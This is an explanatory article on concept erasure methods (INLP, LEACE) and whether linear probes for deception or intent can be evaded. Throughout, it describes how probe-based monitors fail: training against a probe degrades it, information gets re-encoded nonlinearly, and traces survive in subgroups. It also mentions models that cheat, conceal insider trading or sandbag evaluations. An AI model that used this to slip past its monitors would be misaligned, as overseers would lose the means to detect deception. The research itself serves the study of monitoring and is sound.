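# Concept erasure and whether a model's intentions can escape linear probes

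## What does concept erasure have to do with reading a model's intentions?

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some property of a language model's processing from the numbers the model computes internally. Safety researchers train these probes to detect, for example, when a model is about to deceive its user. In concept erasure, an experimenter edits those internal numbers so that a given class of classifiers, such as linear probes, can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. After some of these edits, the model behaves almost as before. If behaviour can survive the loss of everything a linear probe can find, a model might act on an intention that no linear probe would detect.

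### Activations, probes and scores

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often has thousands of coordinates. A model with 40 layers computes 20,000 activations for a 500-token prompt before it writes anything, so anyone who wants to read one has to choose a layer and a token position.

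A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation x by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, so the score is w·x + b. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far x lies along it. The experimenter collects activations from labelled examples, say 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest, and fits w and b so that the scores separate the two groups. The usual method is logistic regression, which also converts the score into a probability. For a response of many tokens, the experimenter can average the scores across tokens.

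Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes for cyberattack requests that performed about as well as prompted Gemini models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. The paper's best designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are nonlinear monitors, which can compute more than a weighted sum.

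To turn a probe's scores into an alarm, someone has to pick a threshold above which examples are flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of honest examples that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also raises more false alarms, so researchers often report a figure that covers all thresholds, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC may still raise too many false alarms to be usable, since even a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms in a million honest responses.

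### What an intention probe is trained on

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, and measured AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence, and later tests found settings where such probes do far worse.

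*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a probe with contrasting instructions. The model receives the prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or a version about a deceptive person. The experimenter then inserts the same factual statement as the model's reply to either prompt, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the...". The experimenter leaves the last five tokens out of the training data so that the probe cannot learn from whether the statement turns out true. The probe, a logistic regression, then learns to predict which of the two prompts preceded the statement.

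So the label "deceptive" means, at this stage, that the activation came from a run with the deceptive prompt. Nobody has located an intention inside the model. In practice, an intention is a labelled internal state that precedes and drives a behaviour, and the experimenter supplies the label. The choice of prompt greatly affects how well the probes perform. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, facts, layers and token positions, and found that the choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%.

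Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labels for strategic deception are hard to justify because they rest on claims about a model's beliefs and goals. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only have a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model told to play a deceptive character doesn't clearly fit either description.

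*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the case where the true answer and the answer prescribed by the instructions are the same on every training example. A probe that fits one then fits the other equally well, so you can't tell from the training data which of the two it tracks.

Some intentions can be labelled more firmly, by what the model went on to do. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied when the decision to call an external tool, such as a search function, becomes readable in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool from its activation just before the first token of reasoning. The AUROC exceeded 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and 0.95 in three of them.

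They then tested whether the direction influences the decision. They subtracted the average activation before "no tool" decisions from the average before "tool" decisions, then steered the model by adding or subtracting multiples of the difference while it ran. Steering flipped 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and 11 to 79% at the strongest setting with reasoning switched on. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play songs when it wasn't steered, but set the volume to 100 when it was.

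Even here, it is unclear what the probe detects. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) obtained similar results for answers to two-choice questions. Their AUROCs were above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering along their directions was more effective than steering along random directions of the same size. They think the directions probably represent general concepts such as "implausible", from which the answer follows, rather than anything like "my answer is no".

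### The argument from erasure

Steering shows that adding a direction can change a decision. It doesn't show that the decision needs that direction, since the network might carry the same information elsewhere or in another form. Concept erasure addresses the question of need, because it takes the information away. The argument against linear probes starts from there:

1. An experimenter can remove all linear information about a concept from a model's activations, so that no linear probe predicts the concept better than a constant guess.
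2. After some of these removals, the model's behaviour barely changes.
3. So the behaviour need not depend on linear information about the concept.
4. So a model could act on an intention that linear probes miss.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a concept can be erased so that no linear probe can detect it, and gave a formula for the edit. Evidence about how erasure affects behaviour comes from experiments such as those of Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they erased that information from BERT's last layer, its word prediction accuracy went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Erasing other grammatical concepts,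 such as parts of speech, severely damaged word prediction, so erasure leaves behaviour nearly unchanged only for some concepts.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the third claim to the fourth. Elazar and colleagues interpret the phrase result to mean that this part of BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries. If they are right, the experiment contains nothing like a hidden intention, because an intention has to drive behaviour. The argument needs a case in which a concept drives the model's behaviour and survives erasure in a form that linear probes cannot read.

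Belrose and colleagues note that when a class of classifiers fails to find information in an activation, this rules out the model using that information only if the class is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes are not expressive enough, because the layers above an activation can compute many things that a weighted sum cannot. A network can therefore have access to information that a linear probe can't detect. The phrase experiment doesn't settle whether real networks encode intentions this way.

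### Three strengths of the conclusion

The claim that linear probes can miss an intention could mean that one probe can fail, that every linear probe at one layer can fail, or that every linear probe at every layer can fail. These claims differ greatly in strength, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to tell them apart. It ranks monitors by how much of an original probe an overseer may change: reuse it unchanged, refit a linear probe at the same layer, fit a nonlinear monitor there, move to another layer, or use a separate model.

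In the mildest case, one probe fails but a new one still works. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file, and they penalised the model when a probe for cheating gave a high score. In the version where training could directly alter the activations that the probe scored, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 within 150 updates. A new linear probe at the same layer reached 0.97 to 0.98. The information was still there in linear form, so an overseer with fresh labelled data could have found it again.

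The problem is more serious if every linear probe at one layer fails. Fel and colleagues produced this in DINOv2, an image model, while training it to tell land birds from water birds. They erased linear information about the photograph's background at the ninth layer. A refitted linear probe for the background then reached an AUROC of only 0.59, while a nonlinear monitor stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later, so monitoring several layers would have revealed background information that seemed to be gone at the ninth.

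If every linear probe fails at every layer and token position, linear probing cannot find the intention. None of the experiments above comes close to such a complete failure. It is also harder to produce because a language model's final step, from activation to word scores, is linear. Fel and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that a linear readout gains nothing from a code that is uncorrelated with the concept, so a network with a linear last step has to turn the information back into linear form before its output can use it. But only the information that the next word depends on has to become linear, and that may be the wording of a lie without any sign that it is a lie.

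### Existence, reachability and cost

Each of these claims also raises the questions of whether such a network can exist, whether training would ever produce it, and how much capability it would lose.

The easiest claim to establish is that behaviour can be evadable in principle, meaning that some network shows it while every linear probe fails. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is only an enormous table of stored responses, some of them deceptive. Its internals would hold no pattern from which any classifier, linear or not, could predict new lies. This example tells us little about the models that companies train.

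In 2023, Belrose and colleagues left open whether training could get around linear erasure by encoding a concept nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues have since observed this in a very small network, where they repeatedly erased one input feature during training. With 20 or more training steps between erasures, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time. With 10 or fewer, it came to rely on a nonlinear encoding. A linear probe then explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variance, while a small neural network explained 99%. Training can therefore produce an encoding that linear probes miss at one layer, at least when the setup is designed to remove every linear alternative.

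That small network lost almost no accuracy, reaching 0.80 where the best possible was 0.806. Belrose and colleagues found a much larger effect when they erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, an early Meta language model. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Unlike the small network, LLaMA had no chance to adapt to the erasure through further training, so the increase in its error may be well above what it would be for a model that had learned to work without linear information from the start.

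In concept erasure, an experimenter uses labels to calculate what to remove and then changes the activations from outside. A model in ordinary use does none of this, so erasing a concept from a finished model doesn't show that training would have hidden it. Erasure can still show that a network can act on a concept hidden from linear probes. The original model with the edit inserted as an extra fixed layer is itself a network, and if that network still acts on the concept, it is an example of one that acts on a concept linear probes can't detect at that layer.

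The reply also weakens when developers train a model against a probe, because training itself then puts pressure on the activations, and the model needs no plan to hide anything. Fel and colleagues therefore avoid the word "obfuscation", since training routes information around the constraint because doing so keeps reducing the error.

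## How is every linear trace of a concept removed?

Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from BERT with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It works by trial and error:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept, with weights w.
2. Remove the part of every activation x that lies along w, which turns x into x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The probe now gives every activation the same score.
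3. Fit a new probe to the edited activations and return to step 2. Stop when no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

The vectors x for which w·x = 0 form the probe's nullspace, which gives iterative nullspace projection (INLP) its name. One round is rarely enough, because several directions often carry part of the same information. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to erase gender from GloVe, a set of vectors that represent the meanings of words. Before erasure, a linear classifier could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "he" and "she", only lowered it to 80.7%.

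Each round removes at least one dimension, and INLP often needs many rounds. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a probe still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes for correctness in five newer language models still had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds of INLP. A different method, which searches for the one direction whose removal most reduces a linear probe's performance, brought all five to about 0.5, which is chance level.

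So removing a single well-chosen direction can do what removing dozens of INLP directions doesn't. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used a simple method, which was to take the average vector of each class and remove the direction that joins the two averages. On the gender task, removing it protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. A year later, Belrose and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why.

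### The equal-means theorem

In the theorem, "no linear information" means linear guardedness. Activations are linearly guarded for a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss measures how bad a prediction is, given the true label. It is convex if the loss of an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, as is the logistic loss that logistic regression minimises.

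Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. One half of the proof takes a few lines. Take any linear predictor w·x + b and look only at the examples of class i, whose mean activation is mᵢ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so:

average loss on class i ≥ loss of the average prediction on class i

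Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction on class i equals its prediction at the class mean, w·mᵢ + b. If all classes share one mean m, its average prediction is w·m + b for every class. The predictor therefore does no better than guessing w·m + b whatever the activations are, which is no better than the best constant guess.

The other half shows that if the class means differ, some linear probe gets a lower loss than any constant guess. Take two classes, labelled 0 and 1, with means m₀ and m₁, and let p be the share of examples in class 1. The best constant guess gives every example a probability p of being in class 1. At that guess, the gradient of the average logistic loss with respect to the weights w is −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). If the means differ, the gradient isn't zero, and moving w a small step in the direction of m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss.

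The quantity p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) is also the covariance between the activation and the label, so linear guardedness means that every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. This covariance is easy to calculate, and an experimenter can defeat every linear probe, including ones nobody has trained, without trial and error by making the class means equal.

It also explains why INLP is slow. INLP removes the direction of a probe's weights, which usually isn't the direction in which the class means differ. A good probe gives weight to coordinates that help cancel noise, even if their means are the same in both classes.

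### How LEACE finds the smallest edit

Many edits make the class means equal. Replacing every activation with zeros does this, but it also destroys all other information in the activations. An affine edit multiplies each activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the affine edit that achieves linear guardedness while moving activations by the smallest mean squared distance.

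Write μ for the mean activation, Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, and σ for the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the label Z. LEACE then has three steps:

1. Whiten the activations: subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). Every direction now has a variance of 1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated with each other.
2. Project out the direction that covaries with the label, which after whitening is Σ^(−1/2)σ.
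3. Unwhiten: multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add μ back.

For a concept with two values, multiplying these steps out gives a single formula:

r(x) = x − σ(σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

The term σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is, up to a constant, the prediction of Z that ordinary least-squares regression would make from x. LEACE measures the concept with this regression, then removes it by subtracting a proportional multiple of σ, which points along the line joining the class means. The covariance of r(x) with Z is σ − σ(σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)/(σᵀΣ⁻¹σ), which is zero, as the theorem requires.

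Whitening makes the edit as small as possible. An affine edit replaces each coordinate with a weighted sum of the old coordinates plus a constant, and guardedness requires the result to be uncorrelated with Z. The least damaging edit replaces each old coordinate with the closest sum that meets this requirement. Finding that sum is a regression problem that depends on how the coordinates covary, and whitening turns it into an orthogonal projection. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same edit is the smallest no matter how much weight the experimenter gives to different directions when measuring distance.

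A small example shows the difference this makes. Let Z be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let activations have two coordinates. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the overall mean is zero, and the total covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Only the first coordinate covaries with the label, so σ = (1, 0). The inverse of the covariance matrix is ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]], which gives:

- σᵀΣ⁻¹x = (2x₁ − x₂)/3
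- σᵀΣ⁻¹σ = 2/3
- r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − x₂/2, 0) = (x₂/2, x₂)

LEACE leaves x₂ unchanged because it is uncorrelated with the label, and replaces x₁ with the best estimate of x₁ from x₂, which is x₂/2. The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The method of Haghighatkhah and colleagues also achieves guardedness here, but it projects at right angles and maps the activation to (0, x₂). Its mean squared change is the average of x₁², which is 2.

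Suppose also that both classes follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same covariance matrix. That matrix must be [[1, 1], [1, 2]], because the distance between the class means accounts for the rest of the variance in x₁. The best linear probe scores activations by 2x₁ − x₂ and is right 92% of the time. INLP first removes the direction (2, −1). The class means still differ, and a second probe is right 61% of the time. Removing the second probe's direction too leaves nothing of the activation, whereas LEACE keeps x₂ intact.

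In this Gaussian case, LEACE removes all information about Z, not just the linear part. The edited activation depends only on x₂, which has mean 0 and variance 2 in both classes, so no probe can tell the classes apart. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because a Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance. LEACE makes the class means equal, and applying the same map to both classes keeps their covariances equal. If x₂ varied more in one class than in the other, however, a probe that squares x₂ could still partly distinguish them.

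LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP when a concept has many values. For the 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. LEACE needs labels only to estimate σ, after which the same formula works on unlabelled activations. An experimenter who had the label of every activation could make an even smaller edit by shifting each class onto the common mean, which would reduce the mean squared change in the example to 1. But unlike LEACE, this edit can't be inserted into a network as a fixed layer, because it needs a label for every activation.

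The edits that produce (x₂/2, x₂) and (0, x₂) both hide the concept, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) explains when the choice between them matters. Both edits discard the same direction and keep the same information, x₂. A new linear classifier fitted without any penalty on large weights makes exactly the same predictions after either edit. The later layers of a finished model are fixed, however, so they may react differently to receiving x₂/2 rather than 0 in the first coordinate. Erasure experiments on finished models can therefore give different results for different edits, even when the edits hide the concept from linear probes equally well.

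LEACE makes the smallest edit on average, but it can lengthen an activation, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (0.5, 1). Belrose and colleagues found that activations could grow without limit when they applied LEACE at every layer of some models. They fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection. The blend still keeps the class means equal.

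### What the guarantee leaves open

Linear guardedness does not ensure protection against nonlinear monitors unless the data has a special form, as in the Gaussian example. After INLP reduced the linear classifier's accuracy on GloVe to 49.3%, a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the equal-means theorem to classifiers that multiply coordinates together. Guarding against them requires the classes to agree in more than their means. An edit would have to give all classes the same distribution to prevent every possible classifier from recovering the concept.

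Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers only the layer where the experimenter makes the edit. Later layers are nonlinear and can turn a nonlinear trace of the concept back into a linear one. They may also copy the information from token positions that the experimenter didn't edit. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) erased linear information about how spread out a galaxy looks from the activations of AION-1, and could decode it again one layer later. AION-1 has the same basic architecture as language models but takes in images and measurements of galaxies. To remove a concept throughout a network, an experimenter has to repeat the edit at every layer, as in concept scrubbing, and fit each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed.

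The guarantee also holds only for the data used to calculate the means. The means of a finite sample differ a little from those of the whole population, so some linear information survives in new examples. He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using LEACE to erase facial attributes, such as smiling, from the activations of four image models. On the examples used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear probes reached average AUROCs between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

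An AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data is therefore no evidence that the erasure worked, since it would be 0.5 regardless. For a concept with a strong linear signal, He and colleagues show that the squared difference between class means on new data grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. Ten times as many examples cut it to about a tenth. This matters for intentions because language models have thousands of dimensions per activation, and researchers may have only a few hundred labelled examples of a rare behaviour. If the new data comes from a different kind of text than the fitting data, the means can shift much further, and the theorem does not limit how far.

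Equal means over a whole dataset don't imply equal means within parts of it. Ravfogel et al. give the example of a set of short biographies from many professions, where gender may be linearly guarded overall while a linear classifier can still recover it among the nurses. He et al. proved that if a concept is correlated with another property, and the edited activations still carry linear information about that property, then linear information about the concept must remain within at least one of the groups that the property defines.

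They tested this on chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. After they erased the chest-tube concept with LEACE, a linear probe that also received the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.606. Similarly, if an experimenter erased deception across a mixed set of prompts, a linear probe could still detect it within a subset, such as the prompts about finance.

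The guarantee also applies only to the labels used for erasure. If an activation is labelled "deceptive" because it came from a run with a deceptive prompt, LEACE equalises the mean activations of runs with deceptive and honest prompts. Labelling the same activations by whether the model's statement was false would group them differently, and the means of those groups can still differ. Erasing the original label may therefore leave a linear trace of the intention it was meant to capture.

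### Low accuracy doesn't follow from high loss

The last gap is in the definition of linear guardedness, which concerns a probe's average convex loss. People who use a probe as an alarm care about how often it is right. *Null It Out* originally defined guardedness by accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier do better than always guessing the majority class, but equal class means don't guarantee this.

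Suppose activations have a single coordinate. In class A, its value is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise. In class B, it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 otherwise. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the concept is linearly guarded. But a linear probe with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0, which labels positive values A and negative values B, classifies 90% of examples correctly and has an AUROC of 0.81.

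The rule fails on convex losses because its rare mistakes are extreme. With a weight of 0.5, the average logistic loss is 0.88, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess, because one example in ten gets a confident score for the wrong class. Logistic regression would therefore set the weight to zero and miss the rule, but choosing the weight and threshold to minimise the number of errors would find it. More extreme outliers can push the accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%, but it can't reach 100% because classes that a threshold separates perfectly must have different means.

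Haghighatkhah and colleagues knew that outliers distort means, and proposed a variant of their method based on a kind of median. In the example, the medians of the two classes are 1 and −1, so comparing the medians would reveal a difference that comparing the means does not.

Approximate erasure leaves even more room for a linear probe to succeed. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe a probe that gives the correct label a probability only slightly above one half on every example. The probe is always right, even though its loss is almost the same as that of a constant guess. To show that linear probes can't detect a concept, an experimenter therefore has to measure accuracy on new examples as well as loss, and include probes trained for accuracy.

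## What happens to behaviour when the linear information is gone?

Elazar and colleagues called their method amnesic probing. The experimenter runs a network up to some layer, erases a concept from the activations there, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse the network does at its task.

An edit can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the concept, so the researchers added two controls. The random-subspace control removes the same number of directions as the erasure, but chooses them at random. For the other control, the researchers restored the erased labels by attaching a short vector representing the correct label to each edited activation, then retrained the word-prediction step. If accuracy returns, the missing labels can account for the damage; otherwise, the erasure destroyed something else as well.

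### Six grammatical concepts in BERT

These experiments date from 2020 and used a version of BERT whose activations have 768 coordinates. BERT's accuracy started at about 94%, which was high because the input included the word it had to predict.

Erasing information about where phrases start removed 36 directions and left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing 36 random directions lowered accuracy slightly, from 94.00% to 93.75%. Erasing where phrases end gave a similar result. Erasing coarse part of speech, which sorts words into 12 categories such as noun and verb, removed 264 directions and cut accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Removing 264 random directions left accuracy at 89.65%, so the loss of dimensions explains little of the drop. Erasing named-entity labels, which mark the names of people, places and so on, lowered accuracy to 83.14%, compared with 92.56% for the random control.

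The phrase result is less clear-cut when the word is masked and BERT has to predict it from context. BERT's accuracy on this task was 57.71%. Erasing phrase starts lowered it to 56.89%, compared with 57.46% for the random control, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%, compared with 57.27%. These losses are small, but they are more than three times as large as those from random removal, so erasing even the concept with the most clear-cut result in the study has some effect on the task BERT was trained for.

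An average can also hide a large change on some inputs. When the researchers erased coarse part of speech with the words masked, accuracy fell from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns, but from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". If a concept matters only on rare inputs, erasing it could leave the overall score almost unchanged.

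The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret. These labels describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as being the subject of a verb. There are 41 labels, so INLP removes up to 41 directions in each round, and it ended up removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell to 7.05%, but even removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.31%. With only 30 dimensions left, BERT could hardly predict words regardless of what the other 738 had encoded. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.78%, compared with 97.26% for coarse part of speech, so the erasure had destroyed much more than the labels. With the words masked, INLP used 820 directions, more than the activation's 768 dimensions, and accuracy was 4.67% with both INLP and random removal.

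### Smaller edits do less damage

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six experiments with two methods that make smaller edits, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection, developed by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, removes one direction for each class when there are more than two. For dependency labels, both methods removed 41 directions, while the paper's own run of INLP removed 779.

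The table gives BERT's word prediction accuracy after each kind of erasure. The figures in brackets give its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy was 94.12% before any edit.

| Concept | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.74% (4.67%) | 79.49% (93.98%) | 86.82% (93.71%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60% (4.86%) | 65.39% (93.85%) | 70.96% (94.01%) |
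| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% (90.21%) | 86.87% (94.05%) | 90.18% (93.95%) |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than erasing dependency labels, so the experiment couldn't show that BERT uses them. LEACE resolves this, because erasing the labels with it lowered BERT's accuracy by about seven points, while random removal lowered it by less than one. It also brought a linear probe for the labels down to 14.33% accuracy, close to the 11.44% from always guessing the most common label. Giving the labels back restored BERT's accuracy to 96.58%, so the missing labels can account for the loss.

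Erasing coarse part of speech from the same layer of BERT lowered the model's performance by 32 points with INLP in the original experiment, but by only 4 with LEACE. A linear probe did no better than guessing the most common category after either edit, so much of the original loss came from how INLP erased the concept. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest phrase boundaries, because the original data was unavailable, and their results come from single runs.

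The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. This had only mild effects on word prediction until layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11 of 12. With INLP, the effect was largest at layer 6, but INLP had removed so many dimensions that the effect is hard to attribute to the loss of the concept.

Later layers can rebuild a concept that was erased at an early layer, so a mild effect from early erasure doesn't mean that the network can do without the concept. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. These probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than probes on the unedited network, compared with 17 to 46 points when the erasure was at a later layer.

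### Erasing a concept from every layer

To counter this rebuilding, Belrose and colleagues used concept scrubbing to remove linear information about part of speech from seven language models. They fitted the edits on about 4 million tokens of text, labelled by an automatic tagger, and measured the effect on another 4 million.

Scrubbing raised LLaMA 7B's error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Guessing each token by its overall frequency, with no context, gives an error of 2.90, so scrubbing removed almost half of the model's advantage over that simple guess. The error of the larger LLaMA 30B rose more, from 0.62 to 1.96.

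Some of this damage probably goes beyond the concept. After scrubbing, Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 12B, two open research models, had errors of 3.57 and 3.20. Guessing from token frequency alone, without context, gives 2.66 on their data, and a model that had lost only part of speech should do at least that well. The size of the effect also depends on the erasure method. An older one that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24. Still, random removal had almost no effect on the larger models, so part of speech is a clear case where erasing the linear information changes behaviour a great deal.

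Phrase boundaries hardly mattered in BERT's last layer, but they can matter a great deal in another network. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a six-layer transformer to translate English into Japanese, and another to turn sentences into logical formulas. They then tested both on sentence structures missing from the training data. For example, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects in training ("gave the pen on the table to Liam") but described indirect objects in the test ("gave the girl in the room a hat").

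The whole translation network got 47% of the new sentences right, but one part of it got 91% right on its own. Erasing information about where phrases begin and end from that part reduced its accuracy almost to zero. The same happened in the network that produced logical formulas. Whether erasure changes behaviour therefore depends on the task as well as the concept and the layer.

### Gender and the choice of what to measure

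Scrubbing has done the least harm when the concept removed was a speaker's gender. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow, 2024) scrubbed gender from Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, two models that turn speech into text. Linear probes for gender then performed close to chance at each layer. Wav2Vec2's word error rate rose from 2.76% to 2.77% on audiobook recordings, and from 23.96% to 24.18% on short sentences read in various American accents.

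Wav2Vec2 is the closest example in this literature of a network that keeps working after a concept's linear trace is removed at every layer. Nonlinear probes could still find gender in the edited activations, especially in the early layers, and those layers converted it back into linear form before the next edit removed it again. The researchers could no longer recover it in the last two layers. But a transcript mostly doesn't depend on the speaker's gender, so using gender would do little to help a recogniser.

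HuBERT did worse, with its error rate on the audiobooks rising from 2.07% to 2.90%, a relative increase of 40%. Krishnan and colleagues ran no random-subspace control, so it isn't clear whether HuBERT was using gender or whether the edits damaged something else.

The biographies experiment in *LEACE* shows that the apparent effect of erasure depends heavily on which behaviour the experimenter measures. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's summary activation for each biography. The accuracy of a linear classifier that predicted the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, which looks like a small change.

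They also measured the classifier's bias by comparing how often it recognised women and men in each profession. Erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, so gender had been influencing the classifier's decisions, though overall accuracy had barely reflected this. When they fitted a new profession classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158. This was possible because guardedness across the whole dataset doesn't guarantee guardedness within each profession.

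The same could happen with a rare intention. If a model lies in one answer out of a thousand, erasing whatever drives the lies could change all of those answers without changing the model's average score.

### Removing one direction doesn't erase a concept

Many experiments remove only the direction of a single probe, which takes much less compute than INLP or LEACE. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether this edit reveals anything about what a network depends on.

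Jiang trained small networks on three tasks in which they had to keep track of something as they read a sequence and give the current answer at every position:

- Parity: the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- Permutations: each token rearranges three objects in one of two ways, and the answer is their current order, out of six possible orders.
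- Nesting depth: the input is a sequence of opening and closing brackets, and the answer is how many brackets are open, up to ten.

These tasks suit the question because the concept is also the answer the network has to give. A network that computes parity correctly must have information about parity somewhere, whereas BERT might predict words without using phrase boundaries.

Jiang used five kinds of network: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens as a transformer does), and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Each had four layers and activations with 128 coordinates. Jiang trained each kind four times on each task, from different random starting points, for 60 runs in total.

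On parity and permutations, removing a probe's direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by between 0 and 4.9%. New probes that Jiang fitted to the edited activations could still decode the information, so the small drop doesn't show that the networks didn't need it. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. For Mamba on parity, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the edit and 0.988 after it.

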